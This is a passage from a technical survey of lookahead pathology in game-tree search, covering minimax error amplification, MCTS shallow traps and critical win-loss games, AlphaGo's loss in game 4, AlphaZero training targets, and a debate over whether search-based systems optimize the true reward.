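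Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, set the share of 1s at 38.2%, so that the side to move has won in 61.8% of positions. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, which happens with probability 0.618² = 0.382, so the same shares recur at every level of the tree. *Golden games* (Larsson and Babichenko, 2019) shows that with any other share, the winner in random trees of this kind becomes practically certain as the tree gets taller.

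Nau's evaluation function counts the 1s on the board. This is a sensible estimate, and it gets much more accurate toward the end of the game. Nau calculated how often a player picks the right move when one of the two moves wins and the other loses. A player who compares the two counts is right 94.7% of the time three plies from the end, but only 58.8% fifteen plies from the end.

From the fifteen-ply position, the share of right choices falls to 56.8% with a four-ply search, 54.6% with nine plies and 50.1% with thirteen, which is no better than chance. It falls even though a deeper search reaches smaller boards, where the count is more reliable. With fourteen plies the share jumps to 100%, because one ply from the end the count always ranks a won board above a lost one.

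The nine-ply search shows most clearly that minimax, rather than the evaluation function, is the main source of error. The search scores boards six plies from the end. A player with seven plies to go can choose between such boards directly, and comparing their counts gives the correct choice 76.5% of the time. Passing equally good scores up through eight plies of minimax destroys most of that information.

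### How errors pass up the tree

The mechanism is easiest to see if the evaluation function returns only two values, won or lost for the side to move. Let p be the chance that it scores a lost position as won, and q the chance that it scores a won position as lost. In *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, Luštrek (2004) derives how p and q change when minimax passes these values up one ply, assuming that positions are independent of each other.

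Take a lost position first. Both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, and the search recognizes the loss only if it scores both of them correctly. One mistake is enough to make the position look won:

new p = 1 − (1 − q)²

In a won position, at least one move leads to a position that the opponent has lost. With wins at 61.8%, about 76.4% of won positions have one winning move and 23.6% have two. Where there is one, the search scores the position as lost if it misses the winning move and also scores the losing move correctly. Where there are two, it has to miss both:

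new q = 0.764 × p × (1 − q) + 0.236 × p²

If both error rates start at 10%, the first ply gives p = 1 − 0.9² = 19.0% and q = 0.764 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.01 = 7.1%. Since 38.2% of positions are lost and 61.8% are won, the overall error is 0.382 × 19.0 + 0.618 × 7.1 = 11.7%. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures.

| Plies of minimax | Lost scored as won (p) | Won scored as lost (q) | Overall error |
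|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 36.1% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 27.5% | 25.4% |

These errors worsen the choice of move as well as the score. When one of two moves wins and the other loses, the chance of picking the wrong one is the average of p and q. If the search misjudges both moves, it picks the wrong one, and if it misjudges only one, the scores tie and it picks at random. An engine that scores its two moves directly is wrong 10% of the time. Three more plies of search raise the error rate to 18%, and Luštrek finds that it approaches 50% as the search gets deeper.

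The cause is the same selection that produces the optimizer's curse. At each ply the side to move takes the score that is best for it, so a single error in its favour is enough to mislead the search. With two moves to choose from, there are two chances of such an error. When the error rates are small, each ply changes p to about 2q and q to about 0.764p, so both rates grow by a factor of about 1.53 every two plies.

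An error has more chances to affect the result when each position has more moves. If the share of wins is again balanced so that it recurs at every level, the same arithmetic shows the error growing by a factor of 3.9 every two plies with ten moves per position, and 6.9 with thirty. An evaluation function would have to improve very quickly with depth to offset this growth. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports Pearl's own condition, which is that in a certain class of games the error must shrink by more than half with each additional ply. In the simple two-move tree above, a reduction of about a fifth per ply would be enough as long as the errors are small.

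To test the effect of having more moves per position, Nau simulated 3,200 games for each combination of game length and number of moves. When Pearl's game had two moves per position and seven plies remained, searching five plies ahead instead of one raised the share of right choices from 76.2% to 81.1%. With five moves per position, the same increase in depth lowered it from 59.4% to 53.8%.

The 1983 paper also contains a theorem about ties. Suppose the evaluation function has some minimum chance of giving any position its highest possible score, more or less regardless of the scores it gives neighbouring positions. If there are enough moves, a deep search will almost always find that every move leads to this score, and the engine has to pick at random. Counting 1s doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since a lost board can never get the top count, but the games became pathological anyway.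 The theorem therefore covers only some cases of pathology.

### Why chess mostly escapes

None of this fits the record of chess programs, which gained strength with almost every extra ply. One early explanation was that chess evaluation functions become more accurate toward the end of the game. Nau asked two chess programmers, Tom Truscott and Ken Thompson, who had built Belle, and both disagreed. Chess evaluation functions of the time were notoriously bad in the endgame. Besides, the count in Pearl's game does become more accurate toward the end, and the game is still pathological.

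Nau favoured the explanation that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other. A player who is a rook ahead will still be a rook ahead after most moves. To test this, Nau kept the board and rules of Pearl's game and changed only how the 1s are placed. Each move gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square contains a 1 if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. Squares that share most of their path therefore tend to have the same result. Fourteen plies from the end of this game, increasing the search depth from one ply to twelve raised the share of right choices from 87.7% to 98.1%. Nau tested versions with up to six moves per position, and none was pathological.

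According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, this clustering of similar values was the major feature of practical games that Beal's model had left out. Luštrek built it into a model in which positions have numerical scores instead of being only wins or losses. Each position's true score differs by a random step from the previous position's, and the evaluation function adds random noise. Deeper search reduced errors for nearly all settings, except in a version that confined scores to a range too narrow for positions to differ naturally from their predecessors.

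Numerical scores help because taking the better of two noisy scores reduces the noise. If two replies are equally good and their errors are independent, the higher score varies 83% as much as either score alone. It is also too high on average, but this bias is the same for every move the engine compares, so it cancels out. If the true difference between moves stays the same size, each ply makes it easier to detect. Luštrek assumes this in a mathematical analysis, and concedes that the explanation is less general than one might wish. The basic assumption holds in chess. Across 450,000 positions that the chess program Crafty visited during a game, the scores of successor positions clustered around the score of the position they came from.

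Pearl doubted that the resemblance was strong enough in real games and offered a different explanation. Chess games can end at almost any point, by checkmate for example, whereas Pearl's game always runs to its full length. A deeper search in chess therefore finds more positions with exact results, and these could offset the errors that minimax amplifies.

In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (1985) tested this idea without changing the game. Abramson argued that what matters is having a position's exact value, whether or not the game has ended there. Some boards in Pearl's game are obviously decided. If a row consists entirely of 1s, the player who cuts horizontally can keep that row to the end and win. A column of 0s gives the other player a win in the same way, and a diagonal of 1s is also a win for the horizontal player, who moves last. Abramson's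 second evaluation function detects these patterns and gives such boards the highest or lowest possible score, so the search can't choose a board with more 1s over a known win. On all other boards it counts 1s, like the first function.

For each board size, Abramson generated 100 games in which one player saw only its own next moves and the other searched ahead to various depths. In every case where deeper search hurt the player who only counted 1s, it stopped hurting once both players could recognize the patterns. The patterns also made a difference in games too small to be pathological. In a twelve-ply game, a player who looked ten plies ahead won 66 games out of 100 by counting and 90 with the patterns. The standard error for 100 games is up to five percentage points, so the difference between 66 and 90 is well outside that range, but a slight decline from deeper search could have gone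 unnoticed.

Early endings don't always favour minimax, though. In *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, Chi and Nau compared minimax with the product rule on small versions of kalah, a board game in which players capture stones. The product rule combines scores by treating them as independent probabilities of winning. If the two available moves win with probabilities a and b, it values the position at 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), while minimax takes the larger of a and b. At a search depth of six plies, minimax did better in 41.6% of the decisive pairs of games under the normal rules, which end the game as soon as a player cannot move. When Chi and Nau removed these early endings, that figure rose to 63.4%, the opposite of what Pearl's explanation would suggest. But they compared the two rules at equal depth, so they didn't test whether searching deeper does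 harm.

Chi and Nau suggested measuring how often the evaluation function ranks two neighbouring positions in the wrong order. Among pairs where the position with the higher or equal score was lost, they counted how often the other position was won. The rate was 26.3% in kalah, 23.0% in a version without early endings, and 29.5% in a version that did not let players move twice in a row. Minimax did best in the version without early endings, which had the lowest rate, while the product rule was better at every depth in the version with the highest rate.

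### Where the effect does occur

The various explanations fit together better than they first seemed to. Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007), in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, began to vary the main factors at the same time, where earlier work had mostly looked at one of them. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, then settled on three:

- the number of moves in each position, with more moves making pathology more likely
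- local similarity, meaning how closely the true values of neighbouring positions agree, with less similarity making it more likely
- granularity, meaning how many different scores the evaluation function can give, with fewer scores making it more likely

Pearl's game with many moves is unfavourable to deeper search on the first two factors, and the error table above assumes the coarsest possible evaluation, with only two verdicts. Chess also has many moves, but its neighbouring positions are usually similar and its evaluation functions distinguish hundreds of scores.

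Deeper search can make decisions worse even in ordinary games. Nau and colleagues examined two chess endgames and modified versions of kalah, and found this effect in certain parts of chess and some variants of kalah. It is plausible in chess endgames because a single king move can turn a win into a draw without changing the material.

Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games where deeper search helps overall probably contain parts where it hurts. A later article, *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (2018), gives an analysis implying that every game both players can win should have such parts. It also describes a version of minimax that tries to recognize them and stops searching there. In kalah, this version chose better moves than ordinary minimax when the degree of pathology was high. It's hard to say how much a chess engine could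 gain from this, as most extra plies help in chess.

Another option is to replace minimax. *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 1985) compared it with the product rule and with average propagation, a rule halfway between the two. Each of 1,600 ten-ply Pearl games was played twice, so that each side started once. Of the boards on which the same rule won both times, average propagation won 77.4% against minimax with an eight-ply search. But a student of Nau, Purdom and Tzeng found that minimax was markedly better than either alternative in Othello. The alternatives also use every score in the tree, so alpha-beta search can't skip any branches, and with equal computing time they would search only about half as deep.

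### Shallow traps in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS also lets every score it finds affect the result. It did very well in Go, but it played chess rather badly until neural networks arrived. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) blamed its weakness in chess on what they called shallow traps.

A player falls into a trap by making a move after which the opponent can force a win. The trap's level is the number of plies the win takes. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, and whatever the player replies, the opponent's next move wins. A four-ply minimax search from the position before the bad move is certain to find this trap, since it covers the bad move and the three plies of the win.

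Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues took positions from 200 games by grandmasters and from 200 games in which a program chose a third of the moves at random. Up to 15% of the positions 47 plies into the semi-random games contained a trap of at most level 5. In the grandmaster games, the figure was still about 12%. In Go, which players win by surrounding territory over the whole board, one line of play is very unlikely to end abruptly while another lasts dozens of moves longer.

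They then ran UCT, the standard form of MCTS, until it had examined as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap, and compared the values it assigned to various moves. The move into the trap should have had a value close to −1, which stands for a certain loss.

| Level of trap | UCT's preferred move | Best move by seven-ply minimax | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
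| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

Each row comes from a single position, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. UCT ranked the losing move last every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the margin was at most 0.010, and a move that loses by force scored almost as high as the best one.

One possible reason is that UCT had hardly explored the bad move. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this by starting the search from the position after it, so that every visit went through the trap. At level 3, UCT quickly found the forced win, and the value it gave the position fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7, the value generally stayed above −0.15 even after UCT had examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed, though in some runs it found the level-7 win sooner. UCT spent nearly 70% of its effort on positions deeper than the winning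 line at level 5, and nearly 95% at level 7.

So even when an exact result is only a few plies away, it may not help the search much. The opponent has one winning sequence among many harmless ones, and UCT averages the harmless ones into the move's value until it concentrates its visits on the right replies. UCT finds the true value in the limit, but an engine has to move long before that. The same problem probably affects smaller mistakes, such as allowing the forced loss of a piece, which are much more common than forced losses of the game.

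### Critical win-loss games

An engine that misses a trap after 1,000 visits and again after 10,000 has a weakness, but this isn't lookahead pathology, because the extra search neither helped nor hurt its choice of move. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT can choose worse moves when it has more time.

They needed games large enough for long searches whose correct moves they knew in advance. Pearl's game is awkward for this because its tree has to be filled in from the bottom, which means keeping all of it in memory. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated their trees from the top:

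1. The starting position is a win for the side to move.
2. If a position is lost for the side to move, all moves from it lead to positions that the opponent wins.
3. If a position is won, one randomly chosen move keeps the win. Each of the other moves throws it away with probability γ (gamma), which they call the critical rate, and otherwise also keeps it.

At γ = 0 a winning player can't blunder, and at γ = 1 every won position has exactly one winning move. In a won position with thirty moves and γ = 0.5, an average of 14.5 moves would be blunders. The program creates each position only when the search reaches it, so the tree can be as large as needed. Both players face the same critical rate, so the game favours neither side.

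To make the evaluation function realistic too, Nguyen and Ramanujan collected the scores that Stockfish 13 gives chess positions without searching, and sorted them by which side a 20-ply search favoured. The two groups of scores overlapped considerably, especially in positions from strong play. The researchers then gave each won or lost position in the artificial game a score drawn at random from the corresponding group.

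The main experiment covered critical rates of 0.9 and 1, three numbers of moves per position, two sets of Stockfish scores and five values of the constant C, which sets how much UCT explores moves with few visits. For each of these 60 settings, the researchers generated 500 games with a depth of 50 plies and ran UCT for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 search steps. They measured how often UCT chose a winning first move and divided this by its success rate with 10 steps, so a result below 1 means that extra search made its choices worse.

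At γ = 1, deeper search made decisions worse in every setting. The same happened in games 200 or 2,000 plies deep and, with minor exceptions, when the scores came from an Othello program instead of Stockfish. At γ = 0.9, the harm was clearest with many moves per position and a high value of C. At γ = 0.5, there was almost none.

Alpha-beta search was pathological in these games too, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This fits the earlier finding about local similarity, because a high critical rate means that neighbouring positions often have opposite results. It fits less well with the finding about granularity, since the Stockfish scores take many values. In Pearl's own games, by contrast, UCT showed little or no pathology. Those trees had to be small, at most 20 plies deep with two moves per position or 8 plies with five, so the comparison doesn't show that UCT is generally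 safer.

To see how close real chess comes to γ = 1, Nguyen and Ramanujan measured the critical rate in four samples of about 20,000 positions each, taken 10 or 36 plies into games with either random or strong play. They used a 20-ply Stockfish search to decide which side was winning in each position, and 19-ply searches to decide which side was winning after each possible move. The critical rate was above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the positions. Later in the game, most positions had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

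These figures probably overstate how prone chess is to this problem. The method has no draws and counts any positive score as a win. If the best move in a level position scores +0.1 pawns and all the others score between 0 and −0.3, the critical rate is close to 1, although every move may well lead to a draw. The artificial game also samples each score independently, while chess evaluation functions make similar errors in similar positions. Since the critical rate in chess changes from position to position, a line of play is also unlikely to stay at γ = 1 for 50 plies.

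### Worse choices with perfect scores

The paper's most surprising theorem is that UCT is still pathological at γ = 1 if C is large enough, even though it receives the true value of every position it visits. An engine with such an evaluation function needs no search, because it can evaluate the position after each possible move and play a winning one.

A large C makes UCT spread its visits evenly, so that it fills the tree level by level. With two moves per position and γ = 1, the number of won positions at each level follows directly from the rules of the model. Consider the subtrees below the winning and the losing move, counting the share of positions in each that are wins for the engine:

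| Plies below the move | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The gap between the two moves' shares of winning positions halves with every ply while the number of positions doubles, so each level contains exactly one more win after the winning move than after the losing one. When UCT has filled both subtrees to ten plies, each contains 2,047 positions, and the winning move's subtree has only eleven more wins. Nearly all of those positions arise from mistakes by one side or the other and provide almost no information about which move is better.

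Chance can reverse a lead of eleven. When UCT has visited half of the positions on the next level, its totals depend on which ones it happened to visit first, and the winning move has the lower average about 27% of the time. Ten plies further down, the same calculation gives about 49%. UCT always chooses correctly after one visit to each move, but after six million visits its choice is little better than chance.

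With the true values at the bottom of this tree, minimax would return the true value at the top. UCT goes wrong because a large C keeps it from concentrating its visits on the better moves, so it averages over lines that competent players would avoid. Choosing the most-visited move instead of the one with the highest average wouldn't help, because all moves get nearly the same number of visits.

The theorem requires an exploration constant C of at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for a budget of N search steps, or about 8,500 for 1,000 steps. Ramanujan and colleagues had used 0.4 in their chess experiments. Nguyen and Ramanujan believe they could lower the bound, since their experiments often showed pathology at much smaller values. When they ran UCT with true values instead of Stockfish scores, more search still led to worse decisions when exploration was high.

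So MCTS can get worse with more search even when the evaluation function has no errors to exploit. Researchers had commonly recommended more exploration because UCT tends to overlook good moves, but here more exploration causes the problem. AlphaZero's selection formula favours moves to which its policy network assigns high probability, which should limit visits to obvious mistakes, but Nguyen and Ramanujan tested only UCT. They left real games for later work and recommend that MCTS users first plot decision quality against the number of search steps.

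## Tree search over learned value networks, from AlphaGo on

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Its search used a policy network and a value network. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, then had it play against different versions of itself. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, this produced the first strong evaluation function for Go, which people had thought impossible.

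### Scores learned from results

Unlike a hand-built evaluation function, a value network learns from positions labelled with the results of the games they came from, so its score predicts the result of the game. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, a 70% chance of winning corresponds to +0.4. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

Learning from results removes some of the programmer's misjudgments, but it makes the remaining errors harder to find. Berliner could explain exactly why a program would lose its bishop on a4. A value network has millions of weights, and its errors depend on what its training games contained, so nobody can list them in advance.

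Suppose the network scores a position at +0.4 when its value under best play is −0.2, and the engine's best alternative is a move correctly scored at +0.1. Because of the high score, the search visits the move leading to that position more often, and each visit evaluates another position further down the tree.

If the network scores those later positions correctly, further search corrects the error. Suppose the search finds the opponent's best reply after 20 visits, and every later visit returns −0.2. The move's average falls to +0.2 after 30 visits and to +0.1 after 40, and the search then turns to the alternative. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), an account of building an AlphaZero-style chess program, describes the same process with a move that wins a pawn. The network rates the move highly at first, but the search finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to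 a safer move.

If the network overrates the later positions too, every visit returns about +0.4 and the average stays there. The search can lower the average only by reaching positions that the network scores correctly. If the search considers three moves in each position, 800 visits take it about six plies down. Eight plies down there are 6,561 positions, too many for 800 visits to cover.

The search may also fail to try the right reply. KataGo, a Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, uses an exploration constant of 1.1 and starts an untried move with a score up to 0.2 below that of the position it is played from (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). If all the replies tried so far look equally good, a reply to which the policy network assigns a probability of 1% gets its first visit after about 500 visits to the position, and one with a probability of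 1 in 10,000 after about 3.3 million.

### Game 4

Lee had lost the first three games of the match and played White in the fourth. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. On move 78 Lee wedged a stone between black stones in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. It resigned after move 180.

WGBH (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, as saying that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" on move 87. In between, AlphaGo made four moves while the network still rated its position as good. These figures are the network's own scores, not the averages the search computed from them, so they don't show how far the search had already lowered the estimate.

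In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, forum user Uberdude reports Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had assigned the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. This figure presumably came from the policy network. AlphaGo's settings differed from KataGo's, but a search guided by such a low probability would hardly have examined the move before Lee played it. As Uberdude points out, AlphaGo therefore had little earlier analysis to reuse when it chose its reply.

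That doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the search for move 79 started with the wedge already on the board. Aja Huang, a member of the team, said in a talk in June 2016 that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation, and that after a fix AlphaGo would keep its advantage. If so, 70% may have been a fair estimate of the position after Lee's wedge, and AlphaGo then chose a reply that its search had overrated.

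The error then lasted about eight plies. AlphaGo's searches in the match were much larger than a few thousand visits, so lack of depth alone is unlikely to have caused it. Either the search gave White's best replies too few visits, or the network overrated the positions after those replies as well, and Hassabis's figures fit both explanations.

The game ended 101 moves after the mistake, too late for the result to help the search. In a training game, however, the same result would have labelled all of Black's positions as losses, including those the network scored at +0.4.

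### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero's training relies on such labels. It starts from a network with random weights and repeats the following steps:

1. **Search.** The program searches the current position, with 800 visits per move in AlphaZero and between 300 and 800 in Braun's program. The network scores each new position unless the game has ended there, in which case the search uses the exact result.
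2. **Move.** The program picks a move at random, favouring those with many visits. If an overrated move has collected the most visits, the program will usually play it.
3. **Result.** Both sides continue in this way until the game ends in a win, draw or loss.
4. **Labels.** The program stores each position together with the share of visits that each move received and the final result, seen from the side to move.
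5. **Training.** It draws positions from this store and adjusts the network's weights so that the outputs come closer to the stored visit shares and results.
6. **Next games.** The adjusted network guides the next round of searches.

Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, give the quantity that training reduces, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

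z is the game's result, and v is the network's value for the position. The sum is over the legal moves, where π is the share of visits a move received and p is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and c is a small constant.

The second term trains the policy. If the search gave two moves 80% and 20% of its visits and the network had given them probabilities of 50% each, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also gives them 80% and 20%.

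The first term, the squared error, corrects overrated positions. Suppose the network scores a position at +0.4, but the engine loses 70% of its games from there and wins the rest. If a loss counts as −1 and a win as +1, the squared error is 1.96 after a loss and 0.36 after a win, or 1.48 on average. Training lowers the score toward the average result, −0.4, where the average error is at its minimum of 0.84.

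If each game closes a tenth of the gap between v and z, an estimate of +0.40 falls to +0.26 after a loss or rises to +0.46 after a win. On average, the estimate reaches −0.12 after ten games and −0.30 after twenty. A real network also changes its scores for similar positions, since they all depend on the same weights.

In this loop, the engine's tendency to play overrated moves helps correct them, because the results lower their scores. But the correction can stop early. If the alternative move is worth +0.1, the overrated position's estimate falls to that level after about five games on average. The engine then mostly plays the alternative, so few new results arrive to bring the estimate down to −0.4. The engine still chooses correctly between these two moves, but a search that reaches the same position from elsewhere will overrate it.

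Underrated moves get less correction, because the engine avoids them and rarely sees how they turn out. AlphaZero and KataGo therefore add random noise to the policy's probabilities at the root. Wu found in informal tests that a good move visited because of this noise could still get a bad first score and no further visits. Once a root move has been visited, KataGo therefore guarantees it at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's probability including the noise and N is the number of visits to all root moves so far. With P = 2% and N = 600, that is about five visits. Before training, KataGo subtracts these extra visits from the stored visit shares unless the move proved good.

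### Exact results of imperfect games

The result z accurately records how the engine's game ended, but as a measure of the position's value, it is a single sample of what happens when the current engine plays both sides.

That sample is very noisy. Wu points out that each game provides only one independent result, however many positions it contains. KataGo's main training run drew 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, so about 57 positions shared each result. If the engine wins 30% of games from a position, estimating the average result with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 84 games. Most positions beyond the opening never occur that often, so the network has to generalize from similar ones.

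The results also depend on how well the engine plays. If neither side ever finds the winning reply, the engine can keep winning from an objectively lost position, and training then reinforces the wrong score. If self-play opponents had found Lee's wedge at move 78 only once in 10,000 games, a high estimate for Black just before that move would have been an accurate forecast of those games. Some errors of this kind persist despite long training and heavy search.

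The random moves that the engine makes to explore cause a further bias. Willemsen and colleagues show this in a small one-player game where the player moves along a row of squares. Reaching the far end scores 0.1, leaving the row on one side scores 0, and leaving it on the other side scores −1. The best policy is to keep going straight. But if the end is eight steps away and each step has more than about a 1.2% chance of a random slip to the −1 side, the average score for going straight is negative. A player who learns from these results will prefer to leave the row on the side that scores 0.

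Willemsen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero that used a table in place of the neural network on this game for 40,000 games. With the original training target, it failed to learn the best policy and reached the seventh state only 14 times. They also tried three other targets taken from the search tree. One was the score at the end of the line of most-visited moves from the current position. With this target, the program reached the seventh state 540 times and learned to go straight from every square. All three alternatives also beat the original target in Connect Four and in a small version of the board game Breakthrough, where the three performed about equally well.

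A value estimate can be a better training target than a game's exact result when the game contained deliberate mistakes. Solved games allow a more direct test of such estimates, because a computer can look up or calculate the true values. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses Connect Four and Chomp to study the gap between strong play and perfect play. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) measures the errors of value networks in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex.

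One study compared AlphaZero with a much simpler method that does no tree search during training. For each position, the method scores all the positions one move later and trains the network toward the best of these scores. Exact results enter the training targets only where the next move ends the game, then spread backwards one ply at a time as training continues. The engine plays a random move 30% of the time, but this doesn't bias the target, which is always the best score.

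The simpler method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 visits per move. When AlphaZero's own search used the simpler method's values, the engine did worse than perfect play in fewer games. Without a tree search, the simpler method scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex against AlphaZero with 512 visits, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game).

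Since AlphaZero's results are both noisy and biased by exploration, the experiment doesn't show which defect matters more. Boige and colleagues also hypothesize that the simpler method stayed stable because an overestimate for one player is an underestimate for the opponent one ply earlier, so errors may partly cancel. The earlier example with thirty moves has the same pattern, with scores too high after one ply of search and too low after two. Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-size Go, but in Othello and 9×9 Go their values also strengthened an existing AlphaZero-style program that searched with 200 visits.

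### Does the search optimize the true result?

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen argued about what a system like AlphaZero optimizes. Turner had written earlier that training a system with a reward does not mean it will pursue the reward. Gwern considered systems that plan or search, such as AlphaZero, a clear exception.

Gwern's argument starts from the fact that MCTS finds the best move if it runs long enough. As the tree grows, it converges on the complete game tree, in which every line ends in a true reward, so errors in the network's estimates stop affecting the choice of move. In this view the network is only a cache that saves the search from repeating work. Gwern also noted that MCTS programs playing Go give up stones or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead and take big risks when they are behind. They maximize the chance of winning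 because the reward depends only on who wins.

Turner replied that AlphaZero's search mostly maximizes the output of a network that was trained on rewards. The network might have learned to assign high value to winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger that went along with reward during training. Turner agreed that a system would be optimizing the reward if most of its power came from searching directly on the reward, but denied that this describes AlphaZero.

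A search that reached the true results and one that relied on a network trained to predict wins would both produce the Go behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't show which of them occurred. It does show that such a network tracks winning more closely than it tracks territory.

Gwern is right about the limit as the number of visits grows. AlphaZero evaluates each position with the network only once, and later visits go on to the positions below it. A game with a maximum length has a finite number of positions, so after enough visits, nearly all further visits end in exact results. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT and proved that, in a problem of fixed length, the chance that UCT picks the wrong move goes to zero as the number of visits grows.

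However, their proof treats certain quantities as independent when they are not, as Shah, Xie and Xu found in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019). Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a version with a different bonus, which grows with the fourth root of the number of visits to a position instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. The bonus in AlphaZero's line of programs has a broadly similar form. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), Cömer and colleagues extended this analysis in 2025 to problems where a move's outcome depends on chance.

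Shah and colleagues also show what happens when the tree stops at a fixed depth H and an evaluation function scores the positions there. If the largest error of those scores is ε, then after n visits

error at the root ≤ γ^H × ε + a term that shrinks at best like 1/√n

where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. More visits shrink only the second term. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of twenty plies, the first term is still 82% of ε. The theorem covers a single decision maker with a discount, whereas board games have two players and usually no discount. But without a discount, minimax offers no better guarantee, because an error shared by all the positions at the bottom passes to the root undiminished. The error can wash out only if the tree keeps growing toward the end of the game.

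This can take an extremely long time. In random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of visits UCT needed grew roughly in proportion to B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the length of the game. Alpha-beta search showed about the same growth. For a chess game of 80 plies with 35 moves per position, B^(D/2) is about 10^62.

The worst case is far slower still. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014, first released in 2007) constructs a tree on which UCT does badly even though every score at the bottom is exact. One player makes all the choices, with two moves in each position. In a tree twenty plies deep, leaving the winning line on the first move scores 0.95, leaving on the second scores 0.90, and so on down to 0 on the last move, where staying on the line scores 1. Until the search reaches that 1, each step along the winning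 line looks worse than leaving it.

UCT takes the worse-looking branch only when that branch has had fewer visits, so each position on the winning line needs at least twice as many visits as the next one. The position seven plies from the start therefore needs at least 8,192 visits. Closer to the start, an inequality derived by Coquelin and Munos gives a much higher minimum. If one position needs n visits, the position before it needs at least about e^(n/800). The minimum is then about 28,000 visits six plies from the start, more than 10^15 at five plies, and a number with over 800 billion digits at four. Trying every line once would take about a million visits.

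Coquelin and Munos give a figure of 10^156,837 visits for a version of UCT with a larger bonus. The figure depends on an error in their derivation, which adds exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 when they should double, as 1 + 2 + 4. The corrected formula gives no useful bound at this depth.

Cases this difficult for search are rare in real games, but Berliner's king walk is similar because the score falls for most of the walk, until the king wins a pawn. A policy network would largely solve the problem if it gave the right moves a high probability, but would make it worse if it gave them a low one.

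A search in the opening or middlegame reaches the end of very few games. At move 79 of game 4, a search that considered only two moves per position would have needed about 10^30 visits to cover every line up to the point where AlphaGo resigned. AlphaGo combined the value network's scores with fast playouts, which gave exact results, but only for hastily played games. AlphaZero has no playouts, so until late in the game nearly all its scores come from the network. The main exceptions are lines that end early, such as those ending in checkmate.

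Search still helps enormously under these conditions. Braun's program had a rating of about 1,660 when it simply played the policy network's moves. With search, its rating rose as follows:

| Visits per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Search improves on the network's initial evaluation, but in most positions only a small part of this gain can come from reaching the ends of games. Most of it comes from applying the same network to later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. This works as long as the network evaluates the later positions more accurately than the earlier ones.

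Turner's description is therefore more accurate for a single search. With practical amounts of search, the engine maximizes a learned forecast of the result in most positions, and maximizes the result itself only near the end of the game. Gwern's argument is stronger when training is included, because the engine learns the forecast from exact results and keeps correcting it with new games. But this correction happens only while the engine continues to train, and it fixes only errors that the engine's own games expose. A language model that searches against a frozen reward model gets no such correction.

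## Engines that correct their own evaluation during search, 2020 to 2026

Training corrects a value network between games. Since late 2020, engine programmers have also found ways to correct its scores during a game without changing the network, using information that every search already produces. When a search first reaches a position, the network scores it. If the search then examines the positions that follow, it gets a second score for the same position from deeper analysis. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of the network's error, and the engine can use it to adjust scores elsewhere in the tree.

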